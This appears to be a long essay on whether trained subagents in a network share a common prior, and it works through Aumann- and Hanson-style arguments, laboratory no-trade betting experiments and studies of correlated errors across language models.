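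Present beliefs may not reveal much about priors either. In *Approximately Common Priors*, Lipman (1995) considers any model in which people have different priors but agree about which states are possible. He proves that for any finite number N, there is another model with a common prior in which people have the same beliefs as in the first, up to N levels of beliefs about beliefs. An investigator who found only that John and David knew they disagreed in state α of the first pizza example might have concluded, wrongly, that their priors differed. Lipman's result means that checking any finite number of levels would not settle whether they did.

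Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, concludes that Aumann's defence of the assumption is purely formal and that it is hard to give a common prior any real content. He instead proposes an account based on symmetric reasoning, which may suit subagents better than people. We can expect two copies of one program to reason alike because they run the same instructions, whatever we assume about their beliefs before they had any information.

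### Going back to the first difference

Aaronson defends common priors by asking what could make two people's priors differ. If the cause was different kindergarten teachers, then the two had the same prior before kindergarten, and their later opinions are posteriors that reflect different experiences. If the cause was earlier, we go back further, perhaps as far as their genes. Aaronson then asks how much confidence you should place in an opinion if different genes would have given you the opposite one.

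The regress depends on every influence working like evidence. A teacher who shows a child a map gives the child information, but a teacher who only makes the child more cheerful may change the child's probabilities without giving any. An influence that changes beliefs other than by conditioning can create different priors where there was only one.

For trained subagents, the regress of causes behind a prior is short, because we can list the random seed, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's connections), the training data, the order of the data and the rule that adjusts the weights. If two subagents share everything but the seed, any difference between their priors began with the seed. Hanson's argument concerns this situation, in which an accident unrelated to the facts has given two agents different priors.

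### Hanson's pre-rationality condition

A standard Bayesian model cannot represent doubts about where priors come from, because each person's prior is the same in every state and so everyone is certain of it. Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage at which nobody yet knows who will get which prior. A pre-prior is a probability distribution that describes reasonable beliefs at that stage, both about ordinary events, such as whether the universe is infinite, and about how nature might assign priors. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

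Suppose nature assigns prior p₁ to John and p₂ to David, and let q be John's pre-prior. John is pre-rational if, for every ordinary event E,

q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

So if John began with his pre-prior and learned which priors he and David had received, he would arrive at exactly the prior he has. This has several consequences:

1. Once John knows his own prior, David's prior gives him no further information about E, because p₂ does not appear on the right-hand side.
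2. John's own prior must be informative about E. He can regard himself as someone who would have given E a lower probability only in situations where E was less likely.
3. Suppose P and P′ are two possible priors, and John thinks E would be equally likely if he had P and David had P′, or if they had each other's. The condition makes the probability of E equal to P(E) in the first situation and P′(E) in the second. So P(E) = P′(E), and the two priors agree about E.

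Hanson's example has two astronomers with the same data, who disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite. Suppose John gives an open universe a probability of 0.7 and David gives it 0.3, and each thinks nature was equally likely to have assigned these priors the other way round. If both are pre-rational, they must believe the following:

| | John's pre-prior | David's pre-prior |
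|---|---|---|
| Probability that the universe is open, given the actual assignment | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability that the universe is open, given the swapped assignment | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability of the actual assignment if the universe is open | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the actual assignment if the universe is closed | 0.3 | 0.7 |

John has to believe that nature was more likely to give him a prior favouring an open universe if the universe is open, and David has to believe the same about himself and a closed universe. They therefore disagree about how they got their priors as well as about cosmology, which explains the title of Hanson's paper.

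Neither belief violates the laws of probability, but both are hard to reconcile with what we know about people. Genes for optimism, if there are any, pass from parents to children at random. Your sister's chance of inheriting one is the same as yours, and it doesn't depend on whether optimism is justified. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson describes someone who learns that a probe has just changed his prior at random and would presumably want to reverse the change.

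It is hard to say what someone believed about genetics before he had any beliefs. Hanson addresses this by conditioning the pre-prior on background information B, which gives q(E | p₁, p₂, B) = p₁(E | B). If B contains the rules of inheritance, an agent who accepts them can't let his beliefs depend on his own genetic quirks. Hanson allows that a prior might still depend on traits the whole species shares, since these would not make its members disagree.

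His argument is attractive because it assumes little. It requires only that each agent's beliefs about the world fit his beliefs about how he came to hold them. John and David need not have the same pre-prior, or even know each other to be rational.

### Two subagents with different random seeds

Hanson's argument seems to extend to neural networks, though he does not discuss them. Suppose two subagents have the same architecture, training data and scoring rule, and differ only in their random seeds. After training, one assigns a probability of 0.7 to the universe being open and the other assigns 0.3. The seeds were generated by a process unconnected to whether the universe is open, so swapping them would have swapped the subagents' priors without changing how likely the universe was to be open. If both subagents accept this account and are pre-rational, they must assign the same probability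 to an open universe.

The training data may contain a great deal of information about the universe, so each subagent has good reason to let the data influence its beliefs. But the data would be the same if the two subagents had swapped seeds, so the data can justify the opinions they share but not their differences of opinion.

Some seeds might lead to better predictors than others. If John has forecast new events more accurately than David, both have a reason to trust John's prior more. His better record therefore supports moving both of them towards John's prior, rather than letting their priors differ.

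Subagents inside a single network usually differ in more than their random seed, because they receive different signals from the rest of the network. But two groups of units may begin with interchangeable connections, so that only their random initial weights determine which group takes on which task. Swapping those weights would make each group develop as the other did. Hanson's argument would then apply to any difference in belief that resulted from the initial weights, but not to differences due to the groups' current inputs.

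The condition rules out keeping the gap but doesn't identify which probability the subagents should adopt instead. A discussion under Abram Demski's post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* offers an argument for averaging. One commenter imagines that everyone rolls a die for each proposition and takes a tenth of the result as a prior probability. The average is 0.35, and he asks why anyone should move from one worthless number to another. The reply is that averaging removes noise. Whether the proposition is true or false, switching from a die roll to 0.35 reduces expected squared error by about 0.03, the variance of the rolled probabilities. The new number no longer depends on luck, though it may still be a poor estimate, and a proper Bayesian update would be better.

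### A robot whose prior came from a coin

Wei Dai, a critic of Hanson's argument, proposed a test case that Demski retells. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. Suppose the robot gets 2/3. It knows how the programmer chose its belief, and it has to predict one toss of a different coin.

To be pre-rational, the robot would need a pre-prior in which the second coin has a 2/3 chance of heads when the programmer's coin selected 2/3, and a 1/3 chance when it selected 1/3. But the two tosses are independent, so the chance must be the same in both cases, and no pre-prior can meet both requirements.

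The robot still obeys every law of probability. It can acknowledge that the programmer chose its belief at random, condition on that fact, and remain at 2/3, because under its prior the programmer's toss is independent of the next one. If the programmer builds a second robot with the belief 1/3, the two will bet on the next toss at even odds, even though they have the same maker, the same information and the same accurate account of their origin. Each expects to gain about 33 cents per dollar staked.

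Pre-rationality therefore describes what a rational subagent would believe, not what training will produce. Training could create subagents like the two robots, particularly on questions where it never scores them. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, an entry Demski helped write, gives a similar example in which a drunk programmer types a random number into an AI system as its level of optimism. The system learns to predict the world accurately, but the number still affects its views about anything it doesn't know.

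Hanson and Demski both think something is wrong with the robot. Wei Dai's more serious complaint is that pre-rationality includes no method the robot could use to improve. Hanson replies that he was proposing one more constraint on rational belief, not a procedure for becoming rational from any starting point. Demski thinks this doesn't answer the complaint, because the robot is a perfectly good Bayesian by the usual standard, not irrational in some arbitrary way, and nothing in its beliefs gives it a reason to change them.

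Demski also doubts that pre-priors can persuade anyone. A pre-prior is an extrapolation that somebody else adds to state the condition, not something the agent has, so it is unclear why the agent should care about violating that condition. Still, Demski finds the intuition strong and gives an example of how a machine could act on it. Cosmic rays sometimes alter a computer's memory. A designer can't prevent every such change, but could write a robot's original beliefs so that when it sees evidence of damage to a particular memory cell, it repairs the belief stored there.

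The coin-flip robot has no such provision, but training could perhaps give subagents one. If a training process showed subagents one another's forecasts and scored their revised forecasts, a subagent that always kept its original forecast would usually do worse than one that allowed for the noise in it. The subagents might learn to discount the effects of their seeds without any theory of pre-priors. They would not learn this from a process that scored each of them in isolation.

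Wei Dai asks whether a subagent that should discount a belief because a coin flip selected it should also discount a goal selected the same way. If so, subagents trained together would have to share their goals as well as their priors, and would have little left to bargain over. Hanson does not accept this extension, on the grounds that beliefs are about the world and values are about the agent. Demski likewise finds it reasonable to average two beliefs that differ because of genetic chance, but not two sets of values.

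The distinction between different priors and different utilities is less secure for subagents than for people, because decisions depend only on probability multiplied by utility. Suppose John gives rain a probability of 0.8 and assigns a value of 1 to staying dry if it rains, while David gives it 0.4 and assigns a value of 2. Both will accept the same inconvenience to carry an umbrella. Hanson notes that any group can therefore be described as having a common prior if we adjust their utilities freely enough. He rejects this approach because calling an event unlikely means something different from calling it unimportant. But a training process that scored John and David only on when they carried umbrellas would not distinguish low probability from low importance. To establish that they had different priors, we would need forecasts or some other evidence of their beliefs besides their choices.

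### Training data as private information

John and David began with the same imaginary orders and trained on different real ones, so it was natural to say they had a common prior and different information. On this view, training data are just like a private signal. Hanson states the underlying principle in a comment under his later post: "Priors don't come from experience."

The subagents can act on this principle only if they can separate what they learned from what they assumed. Suppose both know that each started with a prior equivalent to having seen two orders, one with anchovies, and then trained on eight real orders that the other did not see. Like the coin-tossers in Aumann's example who know how often the other tossed, they can work out from their estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 how many anchovy orders each saw, and both move to 0.5.

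Suppose training erases the counts and keeps only the final probability. John's 0.7 could come from six orders out of eight, from 699 out of 998, or from a starting assumption and no data. Aumann's coin-tossers knew their own tosses, but John can no longer tell how much evidence his number is based on, so he does not know how much to adjust it in response to David's 0.3. Their disagreement comes from different data, but they can no longer treat it that way, so in practice they would behave like subagents with different priors.

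A real network is somewhere between these extremes. It does not store a list of its training examples, but it may encode roughly how much it has learned about a topic. A subagent that learned to give more extreme answers on familiar topics and to yield more readily on unfamiliar ones could partly distinguish evidence from assumption, though it would still need similar information about its rival.

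### When more data brings opinions together

The last two rows of the table suggest another route to a common prior. John and David started far apart, but 800 shared orders brought them to 0.500 and 0.505. Aumann mentions that Savage liked to say of people that, after enough observations, all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong version of this in 1962. Suppose two Bayesians watch the same growing record and agree on which events have probability zero. Then both are certain that their probabilities will eventually become arbitrarily close for every event that the rest of the record would settle, not only for the next observation.

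The condition about positive probabilities is stricter than it sounds because it applies to infinite sequences of orders. Suppose John is certain that each order has an independent 60% chance of including anchovy, and David is certain the chance is 40%. Both give every finite list of orders a positive probability. But John gives probability zero to the share of anchovy orders settling at 40%, while David gives it probability one, so they will never agree, however long they watch. The imaginary orders avoided this problem because they left every frequency between 0 and 1 possible.

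The theorem also concerns only what the record itself can show. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz studied people who use a record to learn about something else and are slightly unsure how the two are related. They found that even vanishingly small uncertainty about that relationship can leave a large disagreement after infinitely many observations.

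Suppose John and David want to know whether a pizzeria uses fresh anchovies, and each starts with a probability of 1/2 that it does. They can't taste the fish, but they can read as many reviews as they like. John is almost certain that 70% of reviews will be good if the fish is fresh and 40% if it is frozen. David is almost certain that the figures are 60% and 40%. In fact, 70% of the reviews are good.

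John is now nearly certain that the fish is fresh. David is surprised, because he did not expect 70% whether the fish was fresh or frozen, so his conclusion depends on the small doubts he had about his own figures. Suppose he had given a frequency of 70% a probability of 0.001 if the fish was fresh and 0.002 if it was frozen, because he thinks a pizzeria with frozen fish is more likely to buy good reviews. He now thinks the probability that the fish is fresh is only 1/3. He would have reached the same conclusion if both doubts had been a thousand times smaller, because their ratio would have been the same.

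John and David now agree that the next review has a 70% chance of being good, as Blackwell and Dubins would lead us to expect. But they disagree about whether the fish is fresh, and more reviews won't change that. Whether a tiny doubt has this effect depends on how quickly the probability a person gives to a frequency falls as it gets further from the one they expect. If David's probabilities had fallen quickly enough, a frequency of 70% would have been overwhelming evidence that the fish was fresh, because 70% is closer to 60% than to 40%.

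Two subagents in a network trained to predict text could make almost identical predictions about the kind of text they trained on while disagreeing about why people wrote it. Training would not correct either explanation as long as both led to the same predictions. The disagreement would appear when the subagents met a new situation in which the explanations led to different predictions, which might also be the first time they had something to bet on.

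Both theorems assume that the parties update by conditioning, which leads to the same beliefs regardless of the order in which the facts are learned. Training changes weights in small steps, and the result can depend on the order of the data. Large amounts of shared data could still bring subagents' beliefs together, but these theorems alone don't guarantee it.

### Whether a network has beliefs to disagree with

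A more radical objection is that the agreement theorem does not apply to language models. In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, an undated draft, Konigsberg argues that a language model's prior is in its weights, not in its training data. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds have different weights, so they do not have a common prior. Konigsberg's main objection is that the models have no beliefs in the sense that Aumann's theorem requires.

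The argument rests on several differences between a model's output and a posterior. A posterior is a probability that something is true of the world, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The model may write "the probability of rain is 70%" because that is a likely continuation, rather than because it has assigned 0.7 to rain. When evidence arrives, a Bayesian revises a lasting belief, but the model computes a new output from a longer input. Konigsberg adds that an output distribution, unlike a belief, does not belong to a subject with a stake in what happens.

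Konigsberg also distinguishes informational divergence, which arises when people have observed different things and can learn from each other's opinions, from functional divergence, which arises when two systems turn the same input into different outputs. If two models disagree only because of functional divergence, he argues, one model's answer is evidence about how that model works and not about the world. A model can even disagree with itself if it generates two answers at random. He calls such cases pseudo-disagreement. By the same reasoning, agreement between similar models is weak confirmation, because their shared construction may explain it.

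Konigsberg answers several objections. One is based on the finding that networks have internal representations that track truth. He replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold, and that a model's outputs may not report those representations anyway. Another objection is that differently trained models carry information, and he replies that this is information about the models. A third is that people violate Aumann's assumptions too. He replies that people at least approximate them, while models lack the kind of state that the assumptions apply to.

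The thermometer example seems to support the other side. If two thermometers in one room read 18 and 22 degrees, we learn something about the room's temperature from each, although neither has an opinion. Likewise, the John who trained on six anchovy orders out of eight can learn about the pizzeria from David's 0.3, because David's training data came from there too. Konigsberg classifies the difference between John and David as functional because he treats the finished weights as the prior. If the prior is the starting point, the same difference is informational. His claim that we learn nothing about the world from such disagreements does not follow from either choice.

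Konigsberg's argument is stronger when the data are the same and only the seeds differ, because David's answer then contains no observation that John lacks. Hanson would agree, and would see this as a reason for John and David not to preserve the difference. Even in this case, John could learn from David's answer that his own calculation was noisier than he had thought.

The strongest reply to the argument about belief is that the theorems require only a set of states, a probability for each event, and a rule that connects these probabilities to information. They don't require a subject with experiences. To bet, a subagent only has to stake decision weight as if an event had a certain probability. If it stakes weight on anchovy at odds that suit someone with a probability of 0.7, it will gain or lose influence accordingly, whether or not it believes anything in a richer sense.

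This reply works only if the subagent behaves as if it had one probability for each event, and Konigsberg doubts that language models do. They can give contradictory answers when the same question is worded differently. Suppose John would pay 0.7 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next order includes anchovy, and 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not. Someone who sold him both would collect 1.2 and pay out 1, so John would lose 0.2 whatever the order included. The seller would not need a different prior or any information about pizza. This kind of inconsistency is a bigger problem for the no-trade theorem than the absence of a subject, because it makes profitable bets possible even between subagents that came from identical weights.

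Konigsberg's account also suggests that a common prior is most plausible between two running copies of one model. The copies have the same weights, which he describes as about as close to a common prior as a non-Bayesian system could come. If they receive the same prompt, any difference between their answers is due to random sampling. But if one reads the delivery log and the other reads the reviews, they apply the same function to different evidence, which closely resembles having private information under a common prior. To rely on the agreement theorem, they would still need to respond consistently to evidence, and they would need common knowledge that they are copies and of the prior they share.

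## Laboratory experiments: do people with a common prior refuse to bet?

An experimenter can give people a common prior by announcing to all the players how likely each state is. She then gives each of them some private information and offers a bet in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If they believe her, and it is common knowledge that they are rational, they should refuse. Many people accept, often, it seems, because they don't ask why the other side is willing to bet.

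### A betting game with three states

Suppose a computer picks state A, B or C with equal probability. It tells John only whether the state is C, and it tells David only whether the state is A. Each then decides whether to bet. If either refuses, both get $10. If both accept, they get these amounts:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | $20 | $4 | $14 |
| David | $0 | $16 | $6 |

The two amounts always add up to $20, so the bet only moves money between them. In state A, David knows he would get nothing, so he refuses. When John learns that the state is A or B, his possible payoffs average $12, which looks better than the $10 he gets by refusing. But David refuses in A, so the bet can take effect only in B, where John gets $4. John should therefore refuse.

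David faces a harder problem when he learns that the state is B or C. His possible payoffs average $11. To see that he should refuse, he has to realise that John will refuse unless the state is C, where David gets only $6.

Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, ran games with this information structure and various payoffs. Their main sample was 58 people at Caltech and UCLA. Each played 40 rounds with randomly changing partners, and learned the state, the partner's choice and their own payoff after every round. They earned $20 on average, plus $5 for taking part.

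In earlier experiments the right answer was always to refuse, so critics could say that any mistake would look like a taste for gambling. Brocas and colleagues therefore chose payoffs for which a fully rational player should bet in half of the cells that contain two states. Their results show how often people made the equilibrium choice, whether that was to bet or to refuse:

| What the player has to work out | Caltech | UCLA |
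|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the other player | 99% | 96% |
| What the other would do if certain of the state (John's problem) | 63% | 48% |
| How the other would solve John's problem (David's problem) | 27% | 22% |

The last two rows leave out cases in which a player could find the right answer just by averaging their own possible payoffs. In David's position, people did much worse than the 50% expected from chance, and about three-quarters of their choices were consistent with averaging. Mistakes were about as common when the right choice was to bet as when it was to refuse, which suggests that people weren't simply betting for excitement.

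Larger stakes made little difference, and their effect was not statistically significant. Another 20 people at UCLA played for five times as much and earned about $100 each. They made the equilibrium choice 58% of the time in John's position and 22% of the time in David's.

### Trade when theory predicts none

Carrillo and Palfrey (2011), in *No trade*, tested a case where rational people would never trade. A seller owns an asset that is worth the same to her as to the buyer. Its value depends only on two signals, and the seller sees one while the buyer sees the other. People still traded between 19% and 35% of the time, depending on how the signals determined the value and on the rules for trading. In an earlier version of the study, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) report that buyers usually gained at the sellers' expense.

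In games where refusing to bet brings a certain payment, some people may bet because they like risk. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer addressed this by making refusal a gamble too. People still bet a good deal more than they should have, according to Brocas and colleagues.

Experience helps more in some settings than in others. Brocas and colleagues found only modest improvement over 40 rounds. They describe similar results from three earlier betting experiments, by Sonsino, Erev and Gilat, by Rogers and colleagues, and by Ylva Søvik. In *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning* (2009), Søvik compared two slightly different betting games. In one, each bad choice was worse whatever the other player did, so a player could rule it out. In the game above, by contrast, David's choice in state A doesn't matter if John refuses.

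People learned more in the market experiment reported in *No-Trade in the Laboratory* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2008). Participants received clues about an asset's value, then named a price at which they would buy and a price at which they would sell. When private information was their only reason to trade, they failed at first to work out that they shouldn't, but came closer to not trading as they saw what happened in the market. The version published in 2011 adds that trade came closest to disappearing when the clues were least noisy.

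Players may learn less from the betting games because mistakes don't always lose them money. In the example, David does better by betting if more than two-thirds of the people in John's position wrongly bet. Brocas and colleagues found that equilibrium choices earned the most in John's position but not in David's, because too many other people made mistakes. A player in David's position who chose whatever had paid well would not have learned the equilibrium choice.

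### Cursed players and shallow reasoners

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed one explanation, cursed equilibrium, in 2005. A cursed player correctly predicts how often others will bet but underestimates how much their choices depend on what they know. Suppose David bets whenever the state is B or C. When John learns that the state is A or B, he correctly expects David to bet half the time. If John is fully cursed, he treats David's choice as unrelated to the state, so he still expects an average of $12 from the bet and accepts.

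A player can also be partly cursed. When the bet takes effect, the cursed view predicts that John will gain $2 compared with refusing, while the correct view predicts that he will lose $6. If he gives the cursed view a weight of χ and the correct view the rest, he bets when

2χ − 6(1 − χ) > 0

which means that χ is above 3/4. So John can partly understand what David's acceptance implies and still bet.

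The other main explanation is limited depth of reasoning, which economists often describe in levels. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on. A naive player in Milgrom and Stokey's example behaves like a level-1 player. In the three-state game, a level-1 player averages the possible payoffs and bets in both John's position and David's. A level-2 player refuses in John's position but still bets in David's, and a level-3 player refuses in both.

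A fully cursed player and a level-1 player make the same choices here, but for different reasons. The cursed player knows how often David bets but ignores why, while the level-1 player thinks David bets for no reason. Only level-k theory naturally predicts a group of people who solve John's problem but fail David's.

A third possibility is that people usually pick the option that seems better but make more mistakes when the difference is small. Someone who knows this has more reason to bet, because their opponent may have accepted by mistake. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009) ran experiments to separate this account from limited depth of reasoning and found evidence for both. Choices were noisy but responded to the payoffs, and in some games people seemed to assume that others reasoned less deeply than they themselves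 did.

Shallow reasoning can't explain every bet. Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues studied games in which the players lose money overall by betting, in *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* (2015). They found high rates of betting even when level-1 reasoning and loss aversion both implied that people should refuse to bet.

### What players look at before they bet

Brocas and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by recording which payoffs people looked at. They hid the payoffs behind boxes, and a player could see a payoff only while holding down the mouse button over its box. A level-1 player doesn't need to look at anyone else's payoffs. In David's position, a level-3 player has to look at his own payoff in state A, even though he knows that the state is not A. He needs that payoff to predict what John expects him to do in A, and therefore whether John will bet.

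People who looked at all the payoffs they needed made the equilibrium choice two to five times as often as those who did not. In David's position, though, even people who had looked at all of them made that choice only about a third of the time.

The researchers then grouped the players by what they looked at and what they chose, without assuming that any of the theories was true. The table shows how often the people in each group both looked at the necessary payoffs and made the equilibrium choice:

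| Share of players | In John's position | In David's position | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 95% | 58% | level 3 |
| 21% | 73% | 21% | looks like level 3, chooses like level 2 |
| 31% | 57% | 15% | level 2 |
| 36% | 18% | 4% | level 1 |

Three of the groups roughly fit the theory of levels, but the remaining 21% are harder to explain. In David's position, they looked at all the necessary payoffs 92% of the time but usually made the wrong choice, so they seem to have had trouble using the information they found.

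This method can't distinguish level-1 players from fully cursed ones, because neither has to look at the other side's payoffs. A mixture of rational and fully cursed players would explain the first and last groups but not the two in the middle, which contain about half the players. Hiding the payoffs doesn't seem to have caused the mistakes, since another 40 people who could see all the payoffs at once made similar choices.

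The groups also differed in how much they learned. Between the first and second halves of the experiment, the most sophisticated group improved from 40% to 71% in David's position, and the third group improved from 44% to 69% in John's position. The other two showed no sign of learning, even though the last group was losing money through its choices in John's position.

### Telling people what they could have inferred

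*On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade* (Magnani and Oprea, 2026) tests more directly whether people neglect what a partner's acceptance implies. In an experiment with 250 online participants, the researchers told people what acceptance implies and observed whether they stopped trading.

In Magnani and Oprea's game, John might hold a blue ticket and David a red one. A ticket of the winning colour is worth $10 and the other is worth $2. Each colour is equally likely to win, and each player gets a private clue about the winning colour. They can swap tickets if both agree, but then each pays a $2 fee. The paper's theoretical thresholds imply that each clue is right 70% of the time.

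Suppose John's clue is red. Based on that clue alone, David's ticket is worth 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $2 = $7.60 on average, and John's own is worth $4.40. A swap therefore seems to gain John $1.20 after the $2 fee. But if David follows his own clue, he will agree only when it is blue. The two clues then cancel out, each ticket is worth $6 on average, and John can expect to lose the $2 fee by swapping. Risk aversion doesn't affect this conclusion, because John would be exchanging one risky ticket for an equally risky one.

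Participants decided in advance what they would do for each possible clue. In one version they considered only their own clue, and in another they considered every combination of both players' clues. These are the most informative results for someone who holds a blue ticket:

| Own clue | Partner's clue | Share who agreed to swap |
|---|---|---|
| red | not shown | 66% |
| red | blue | 32% |
| blue | red | 18% |

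If David follows his clue, a swap can happen in the first case only when his clue is blue. John could therefore have worked out for himself what he learns in the second case, yet the share of people who agree is only half as large there. This drop of 34 percentage points is Magnani and Oprea's lower estimate of the share of people who skipped that step.

The second and third cases contain the same evidence, one clue for each colour, but people were much more willing to swap when their own clue favoured it. They seem to have given their own clue more weight. Some choices look careless, since a third of the participants agreed to a swap at least once when their own clue was against it, but only five did so every time.

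Participants might also have ignored David's acceptance because they thought he was choosing at random, as a level-1 player would. Magnani and Oprea asked participants to predict how many of six reasoning puzzles their partner would solve. Those who expected their partner to do well were just as likely to neglect what the partner's willingness implied. This suggests that participants failed to think about David's reasons, rather than that they had a low opinion of him, though someone could expect him to be good at puzzles and still doubt that he would pay attention to his clue.

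Misunderstanding the rules does not explain the results either. People who answered every question about the rules correctly on the first attempt agreed to swap about as often as everyone else, and people who solved more puzzles themselves agreed slightly more often. But participants had little chance to learn, because they never saw the outcome of a swap, and their incentives were fairly weak, because only a fifth of them received a bonus that depended on their choices.

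Magnani and Oprea also fitted a model to the choices to estimate the effect of each kind of error alone. Neglecting the other side's reasons was enough to make everyone trade, and imprecise choice could make about half of them trade. Giving too much weight to one's own clue could not produce any trade by itself. Removing one kind of error had little effect while the other two remained.

### Why subagents might do the same

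A subagent does not need unusual beliefs about the world to make these mistakes. John, a subagent in a network, might calculate his expected gain from his own signal, stake decision weight on it, and never consider why David accepts the bet. A common prior would not prevent this, but a shared record of both subagents' signals might, since showing people both clues halved the number of swaps without changing the prior. A third of people still agreed to swap, however, so a record might not be enough if the subagents gave too much weight to their own signals.

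We can infer little about subagents from how often people bet in these experiments. People play for a few minutes or a few dozen rounds, whereas training can adjust a network over millions of examples. If training rewarded subagents for winning bets against each other, those that neglected their opponents' reasons for betting might lose influence and gradually disappear. Even this isn't certain, because in the experiment of Brocas and colleagues, so many people were careless that the most careful reasoners earned no more in David's position than they would have by tossing a coin. If training never included such bets, it would not directly correct the mistake.

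People in a laboratory have not been trained together. The experimenter gives them the same odds for one game, but they bring their own beliefs about each other and about whether she is telling the truth. If one subject doesn't believe the announced odds, he and his partner may have different priors, so a bet between them doesn't contradict the no-trade theorem. Distrust of the odds is unlikely to explain most of the swaps in Magnani and Oprea's game. The odds were the same whether or not people saw their partner's clue, and anyone who distrusted the odds would presumably have distrusted them in both cases.

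Doubts about the clues could explain some of the swaps that remained. If John thinks his clue is more reliable than David's, they disagree about what the signals mean, like Alice and Bob in Morris's example. Magnani and Oprea tested a version of this by making the accuracy of each person's clue depend on how many of six puzzles that person solved, from 50% for none to 92% for all six. When a person's own clue favoured swapping and their partner's clue did not, the share who agreed to swap rose from 32% to 50%.

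Participants tended to be overconfident, with 40% expecting to solve more puzzles than their partner and only 22% expecting to solve fewer. But overconfidence does not seem to be the cause, because the more confident people did not give noticeably more weight to their own clues. Magnani and Oprea conclude that people simply pay more attention to a clue that depends on their own skill. Their measure of confidence was the difference between two guesses, which may be too crude to rule out a real difference in beliefs about the clues. Running the same game with copies of one language model would at least ensure that the players had the same training.

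## Measurements on trained models: how alike are beliefs after shared training?

Because nobody can read a prior directly from a trained network, researchers can instead ask several models the same questions and compare the answers. They can also vary how much training the models share. Models from different developers share the least, models that differ only in their random seed share more, and copies of one model differ only in the input they are given.

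### Models from different developers

Companies train their language models on different data, but much of it overlaps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will often agree simply by being right. Their main data came from two public leaderboards:

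| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer if models erred at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer in fact | 42% | 60% |

Having the same developer explains only a little of this agreement. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. Pairs that shared neither still chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different developers.

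The overlap was even larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Extra votes add less when voters' errors are correlated. Under a standard formula, N voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between judges from different model families. Nine judges with that correlation are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Judges from the same family were only slightly more alike, at about 0.44, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different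 families.

Shared mistakes can have causes other than a shared prior. The models may have read the same false claim, or the exam may contain a very tempting wrong option. If the answer key is wrong, two models that know the true answer will seem to make the same mistake. Errors in the key would affect accurate models most, so they could explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues found.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare the models' probabilities as well as their chosen answers. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that two models give to each option, then add up the products. The total is how often the two would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. They average this over all questions and adjust it for the agreement they would expect from two independent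 models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

The score measures overlap in mistakes, though, and two models with identical beliefs can score zero. Suppose every question has two options, and John and David both always give the correct one a probability of 0.6. Their observed agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so κ is 0.

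Identical probabilities would not establish a common prior either. When the pizzeria opened only on Fridays and Saturdays, John and David both gave anchovy a probability of 0.5 before they knew the day, but reacted differently once they knew it. An experimenter has to give the models evidence and see how they respond to detect such a difference, and leaderboard questions don't include that step.

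Multiple-choice questions also leave little room for variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that models are strikingly alike in open-ended writing too, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute three of its central results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Several methods of analysis failed to confirm the original paper's best-known example, that models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. They also object that the original paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, which makes almost any answers to the same prompt look similar. They still found some similarity in their reanalysis, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

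### The same data with different random seeds

Models from two training runs that differ only in the random seed closely resemble Hanson's astronomers, whose priors differ by accident. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that such models can do equally well on ordinary test data and still behave differently under stress tests, which check how a model handles particular kinds of difficult input. It found this in every application it covered, including image recognition, medical imaging and language processing.

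John and David's disagreement about fresh anchovies, which more reviews could not correct, had the same form. The stress tests suggest that training leaves real disagreements of this kind, although the tests measure performance rather than beliefs.

A later study of language models, *PolyPythias* (2025), found more stability. It compares ten training runs at each of five model sizes and concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because runs can have similar average performance and still differ on unusual inputs. The runs also differ in data order, so they do not isolate the effect of the initial weights. This hardly matters for Hanson's argument, because data order is as unrelated to the facts as the initial weights are.

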